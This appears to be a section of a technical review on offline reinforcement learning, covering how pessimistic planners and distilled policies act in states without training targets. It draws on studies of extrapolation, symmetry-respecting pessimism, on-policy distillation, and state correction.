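An edge-of-reach state is a problem for the policy network as well as for the critic. Soft actor-critic updates the policy only at states where stored transitions start, and an edge-of-reach state is never one of them. Because of the critic's error, the policy therefore learns to seek out states where it has no training targets either, rather than just straying into them occasionally after extraction.

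A better model can make this worse. Return to the line of positions, where the critic wrongly values position 3 at 10, and let $\lambda=20$. If the ensemble is unsure about the step from 2 to 3 and gives it $u=0.5$, the step scores

$$0-20\times0.5+0.99\times10=-0.1,$$

and the agent stays away. Now suppose more data near position 2 improve the model and reduce $u$ to 0.1, with $u$ still covering the true error. The score rises to 7.9, and the agent heads for position 3. The penalty is admissible in both cases, but the improved model has removed the protection it gave by accident. Sims and colleagues observed this on Walker2d medium-expert data when they blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones. MOPO failed as the model became more accurate, even though they retuned $\lambda$.

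Keeping a single critic at run time would not solve this, because the agent would compare actions using the same inflated values. An agent that kept all of RAVL's critics could measure how much they disagree in its current state. In the toy environment, this disagreement was much higher at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere. But RAVL uses it only during training and deploys only the policy network.

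## What trained policies do on states without training targets

The edge-of-reach results show that training can steer a policy toward states where it has no targets. The most direct way to learn what the policy does there would be to train a pessimistic planner on a fixed dataset, distill it into a network, place both in states that the distillation never used, and compare the pessimistic values of their choices. A limited search found no such published experiment, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover part of this comparison.

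### The closest experiments

Jeong and colleagues compared policies with and without run-time planning in unfamiliar states. They trained policies with conservative Q-learning and two model-based methods, COMBO and MAPLE, on medium-expert data from each of three simulated robots. They started episodes in states from a random policy's data and ran each policy alone, with the planner LOOP, and with their own planner, RefPlan. RefPlan uses the episode so far to infer which environment it is in and averages its plans over the remaining possibilities. It also subtracts a penalty when the ensemble's predicted returns vary. The table gives average scores over the nine combinations of policy and robot.

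| Starting states | Policy alone | With LOOP | With RefPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 95 | 98 | 103 |
| From a random policy's data | 66 | 78 | 81 |

RefPlan added about 8 points from the usual starting states and 16 from the unfamiliar ones, and LOOP added about 4 and 12. We would expect this if the policies handled unfamiliar states badly and a planner could partly make up for it. But the policies were not copies of these planners, and the gain could come from looking ahead rather than from the penalty. The policies also had less room to improve from the usual states, where they already scored close to 100.

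*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two ways of distilling an offline planner with a reward penalty into a policy. One version updates the policy with soft actor-critic on trajectories the planner generates, and the other copies the planner's distribution over actions. Removing the penalty affected the copying version less, and in 5 of 12 comparisons that version did better without it. The paper interprets this as lower sensitivity to errors in the model. The same result would appear if less of the pessimism reached the copied policy, and average scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

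A distilled planner can stay competent in new settings. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) distills a planner for agents that must follow rules about how to act given what they believe. The resulting policy succeeded more than 90% of the time in the training environment, where ordinary reinforcement learning reached at most 5%. It succeeded more than 75% of the time on floorplans with more rooms than any in training, and more than 60% of the time with new, deliberately vague commands. Measuring how much performance was lost in distillation would require comparing these figures with the planner's own success rates in the same settings.

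### How much unfamiliar states matter

Park and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar states matter on six tasks: two ant mazes, a kitchen robot, and a robotic hand that handles a pen, a hammer or a door. They trained policies offline with implicit Q-learning and then let training continue online. Throughout, they tracked the policy's squared distance from a pretrained expert $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\left[\big(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s)\big)^2\right],$$

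for three choices of $d$: the training states, held-out states from the same dataset, and the states that the policy itself visited.

On many of the tasks, online training reduced error only on the states the policy itself visited. Errors on training and held-out states often did not change at all. Error on the states the policy visited was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already do about as well as they can on states like those in the data, and that performance often depends on how the policy generalizes to other states.

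This is good evidence that deployed policies encounter states they were poorly trained for. It is weaker evidence about how cautious they are, because a policy that brakes where the expert accelerates has a large error even if braking is safer. A policy's average error on the states it visits can also fall because it learns to avoid difficult states, even if it would still act the same way in those states.

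Collecting broader data can reduce the problem. Park and colleagues built datasets by adding different amounts of random noise to experts' actions. On an ant maze and the pen task, policies generally did better with noisier data, which cover more states but contain worse actions. They note that no method can guarantee good behavior on unfamiliar states without better coverage or some assumption about structure, because those states could be arbitrarily different from the data.

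### What networks output far from their data

Near the data, a network's outputs can't change very abruptly. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, bound how far a critic's value at a state-action pair $x$ can be from its value at the nearest pair in the dataset, $\bar x$:

$$|Q(x)-Q(\bar x)|\ \le\ C\left(\sqrt{\min(\|x\|,\|\bar x\|)\,d}+2d\right).$$

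Here $d$ is the distance between the two pairs and $C$ is a constant. The result assumes an extremely wide network, for which training is easier to analyze. Under this bound, a critic that has learned to value braking much more than accelerating in one state should still value braking more in a very similar one. But the bound grows with distance and doesn't determine whether the value will rise or fall, so it is little help at a state like X, the unseen slippery stretch of road.

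For inputs far from the data, the best-known result is from 2023. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output tends to approach a constant. This constant is often close to the best output a network could give without looking at its input:

$$f^*_{\text{const}}=\underset{f}{\arg\min}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(f,y_i),$$

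where $y_i$ are the training targets and $\ell$ is the loss. With squared error, $f^*_{\text{const}}$ is the average target. With the usual loss for classification, it is the frequency of each class. The pattern appeared on eight image and text datasets, with three loss functions and several network designs.

Kang and colleagues also looked for the cause. Training aligns a network's weights with the internal signals that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces signals that match the weights poorly and therefore shrink as they pass through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's bias terms, which don't vary with the input and, in a trained network, add up to roughly $f^*_{\text{const}}$.

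Whether this makes a system cautious depends on what the network learned to predict. In one experiment, an agent earned 1 for classifying an image correctly, lost 4 for getting it wrong, and got 0 for abstaining. One network predicted the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5,$$

compared with 0 for abstaining. As the images became less familiar, the network's predictions moved toward these averages and the agent abstained more often. Another network learned only to name the correct class. Abstaining was never the correct class, so this agent almost never abstained. The two agents performed about equally well on familiar images.

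The same reasoning suggests that distilling a planner's choices differs from distilling its values. Suppose 90% of the training states are ordinary stretches of road and 10% are icy bends, with the penalized values in the table.

| Training states | Share | Accelerating | Braking | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 90% | 8 | 5 | Accelerate |
| Icy bends | 10% | −30 | 4 | Brake |
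| Average value | | 4.2 | 4.9 | |

In very unfamiliar states, a network that copies choices would approach a 90% chance of accelerating. A network that learned the values would approach 4.2 for accelerating and 4.9 for braking, so an agent that compares them would brake. Unlike the choices, the values reflect how bad the rare mistakes are. But this caution is fragile, because if accelerating on an icy bend were worth −20 instead of −30, its average would be 5.2 and the agent would accelerate.

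It's unclear how far this applies to robots or critics. Kang and colleagues studied high-dimensional inputs, such as images, and found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. They left multi-step decisions, imitation learning and Q-learning for future work. Their networks learned from fixed targets, whereas a critic trains partly on its own estimates.

### Pessimism that breaks a symmetry

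Some tests place the policy in an entirely new environment. According to Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer's *Generalization in offline RL* (July 2026), Mediratta and colleagues found in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that popular offline methods did no better than plain imitation in such environments. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that performance there depends less on the amount of pessimism than on whether the pessimism respects the symmetries of the task.

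The main example is a two-jointed robot arm whose hand has to reach the center of a circle. The shoulder can sit anywhere on the circle, but training uses only four positions, 90 degrees apart. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change the best joint movements, so a policy that learns this symmetry can handle every shoulder position.

To isolate the effect of pessimism, they start from given pessimistic values $Q^-$ and distill them into a network $q_\theta$, which outputs a value for each action:

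$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{s}\left\|q_\theta(s)-Q^-(s)\right\|^2.$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest output. The amount of pessimism is the largest difference between a true value and its pessimistic estimate, $\Delta=\max_{s,a}\big(Q^*(s,a)-Q^-(s,a)\big)$.

Their first theorem covers symmetric pessimism, in which rotated versions of a training state have the same pessimistic values. It requires the best action's pessimistic value to exceed that of every worse action by a large enough margin. The network then acts optimally in all the test positions with high probability, however large $\Delta$ is. The theorem also makes these assumptions:

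- The network is infinitely wide and trains until it fits its targets.
- The training states are the ones an optimal policy visits in the training positions.
- The pessimistic values already rank an optimal action first in each of those states.
- The true values don't change when the scene rotates.

The proof compares the network with the average of infinitely many networks that differ only in their starting weights. This average gives the same output at all four training rotations. At angles in between, the distance to the nearest training rotation limits how much its output can change. A single network is probably close to the average, so a large enough margin keeps the best action ranked first.

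One step in the proof doesn't hold in general. The bound on how much the output changes grows with the absolute size of the targets, and the proof replaces the size of the pessimistic values with the size of the true ones because pessimistic values are lower. But a lower value can be larger in absolute size, as when pessimism turns 0.9 into −100, so the required margin may grow with $\Delta$. The conclusion can still hold if pessimism lowers the values of only the worse actions, which also increases the actual margin, and the training rotations are close enough together. It does not follow for a penalty that lowers every action's value equally, because the actual margin then stays the same.

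The second theorem is that mild pessimism can generalize worse than extreme pessimism if it breaks the symmetry. The proof uses a problem in which the agent starts at some angle on a circle. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward of $r$, and actions 2 and 3 do nothing. With $r=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the true values are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 at every angle. The table shows asymmetric pessimistic values with $\Delta=1$ at the four training angles, and the network's values at 45 degrees if it continues the pattern.

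| Angle | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 45° (not in training) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |

At each training angle, all three values are valid lower bounds and action 1 ranks first. But the values of actions 2 and 3 move around a circle as the angle changes, and at 45 degrees this motion carries action 3 above action 1. The agent chooses action 3, nothing happens, and it chooses action 3 again forever, for a return of 0. The network's value of 1.11 is also higher than the true value of 0.9. So even when a network fits valid lower bounds exactly at every training state, its outputs between those states can be too high. (The proof that a wide network really does continue the pattern relies on the same flawed step as the first theorem.)

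Experiments with the robot arm and ordinary networks are consistent with the general claim. The table gives average returns over 50 training runs; the best possible return is about 1. The test positions were 100 random rotations.

| $\Delta$ | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, test | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
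| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The clearest comparison is at $\Delta=1$, where both networks were perfect in training but only the symmetric one generalized well. At $\Delta=10$, the asymmetric network failed even in training, so its low test score isn't purely a failure to generalize.

The improvement with stronger symmetric pessimism comes from how Weltevrede and colleagues created it. They subtracted $\Delta$ from the value of every action except the highest-valued one, so a larger $\Delta$ made the best action stand out more clearly in the targets. An uncertainty penalty does not depend on which action is best, and it may lower the best action's value most if the data contain few examples of that action.

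### Enforcing the symmetry during extraction

In real offline learning, the pattern of pessimism depends on where the data happen to be, so it will often be asymmetric. If the designers know the symmetry, they can add rotated copies of the data and train on those as usual. Weltevrede and colleagues instead recommend a consistency loss during policy extraction:

$$L_{\text{extract}}(\pi)+w\,\mathbb{E}_{s,g}\left[D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\ \pi(\cdot\mid gs)\big)\right].$$

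Here $gs$ is the state after a random rotation $g$, $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $w$ is a weight. This loss penalizes the policy for acting differently in the two states, whether or not the action is right.

The test used implicit Q-learning on ten logged episodes from a single arm position. The suboptimal data came from a policy that acted at random 60% of the time, and the mixed data were half expert and half suboptimal. The table gives average returns at random rotations.

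| Data | No augmentation | Rotated copies in the data | Consistency loss on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Rotated copies worked nearly as well as the consistency loss with expert data, but the consistency loss had a large advantage with worse data. Applying the same loss to the network's last hidden layer instead of its output was no better than rotated copies on the two weaker datasets. The results with conservative Q-learning were similar.

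These experiments show that designers can control a policy's behavior in states outside the data if they know how those states relate to familiar ones. However, the experiments cover one simulated task, and Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be limited to problems with known symmetries. A consistency loss also extends the policy's existing behavior to states it treats as equivalent. The slippery stretch X may look like ordinary road but calls for a different action, so a loss that treated the two as equivalent would teach the policy to accelerate on X.

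### Asking the planner about the student's own states

If the designers don't know of a symmetry, they can run the planner in more states. They can use DAgger in the learned model and also make up states, for example by slightly altering logged ones. This gives the network a cautious target in each new state, as long as the planner's penalty separates the safe action from the dangerous one there.

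Training on a policy's own states can instill a different kind of caution. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, start with a robot policy $\mu$ and a set of costs $c_k$ for things like collisions and excessive force. Their target is a policy that makes costly actions less likely:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(-\sum_k\lambda_k c_k(s,a)\right).$$

With $\lambda=3$, for example, an action with a cost of 1 becomes about 20 times less likely relative to one with no cost. Computing the costs can require information that a deployed robot lacks, such as the exact positions of objects. So PACT trains a student to match the target policy in the states the student itself reaches, and the robot then runs without computing costs.

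PACT strengthens the costs gradually because imposing them all at once could make the student drift into states where it performs badly, and PACT has no task rewards or demonstrations to correct it with. On simulated and real manipulation tasks, safety violations fell by 31.0% on average and task success rose by 30.7%.

The formula would have the same form if an uncertainty penalty $u$ replaced the costs, so PACT shows that a network can learn to act on a penalty it no longer computes. But PACT's costs are known functions of the state and action, whereas $u$ is an uncertain estimate.

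Training targets from a teacher can also harm a policy where the teacher's values are wrong. *RetraQ* (2026) reports a test in which a robot had to insert a plug into a socket. Three methods used critics to adjust the robot's actions and then distilled the adjusted actions into a policy. The adjustments were far larger than those the RetraQ critic had seen in training. One method's policy repeatedly hit the table and never succeeded, and another's succeeded 28% of the time. RetraQ, which constrains how a critic can change an action, succeeded 60% of the time, about the same as imitation alone (55%).

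### A comparison from language models

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compares two ways of training a student language model from a teacher that had learned safe behavior during its initial training, not only in a later stage. In the on-policy version, the student wrote responses and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). In the off-policy version, the student trained on responses that the teacher wrote.

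They then trained each model further on school math problems, which can weaken a model's safety even though the problems are harmless. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded on four benchmarks.

| Model | Before math training | After math training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, after instruction training | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student, own outputs | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Student, teacher's outputs | 0.31% | 15.47% |
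| Student, ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% |

At first, it made almost no difference whether the student learned on its own outputs or copied the teacher's. After the math training, the student that had learned on its own outputs was about three times as safe. But learning on its own outputs wasn't sufficient. When the teacher had learned safety only in a later stage, the figure for a student trained this way rose from 1.78% to 15.82%.

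The on-policy version used the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence and the off-policy version used the forward one, so either this difference or the different source of the outputs could have contributed to the result. Shang and colleagues used only one safety teacher, and the advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared when at least 20% of the later training data were harmful.

For offline reinforcement learning, the study gives some support to the idea that training a student on the states it reaches itself makes the learned behavior more durable. It doesn't test states where the teacher gave no training targets. A language model can also generate its own states exactly, because each state is the text so far, whereas an offline agent needs a learned model to generate them.

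### Returning to familiar states

Another remedy is to train the policy to get back to states that the data cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) calls this state correction ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution"). An earlier method, SDC, first trains the dynamics model $\hat T$ and a second model, $N$, that predicts the next state from the current state alone. It then alters a logged state $s$ slightly to get $\hat s$, and trains the policy to choose an action from $\hat s$ that leads somewhere the data would normally go. In outline, it adds the objective

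$$\min_\pi\ D\Big(\hat T\big(\cdot\mid\hat s,\pi(\hat s)\big),\ N(\cdot\mid s)\Big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two predictions. A later method, OSR, uses a model that predicts which action connects one state to the next, and trains the policy in $\hat s$ to match that model's prediction.

Unlike the usual extraction objectives, these methods provide targets for the policy in states outside the dataset. They are most credible for small deviations, where the dynamics model was trained on similar data. But a familiar state isn't necessarily a good one, and the 2024 paper points out that plain state correction can lead to poor behavior.

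*Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) had taken a related approach by adding a term to value-function training that gives unfamiliar states lower values than familiar ones. It proves that the resulting values are lower bounds on the true ones. The lower values discourage a policy from entering unfamiliar states, but they don't necessarily help a policy that is already in one, for the same reason that a uniform penalty doesn't.

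Returning to familiar states can also conflict with caution. At X, accelerating may be the fastest way back to ordinary road, so a policy that learned only to return there might accelerate. Running the pessimistic planner on the altered states would give the policy a different target, because the planner compares the actions' penalized values, not just how familiar their outcomes are.
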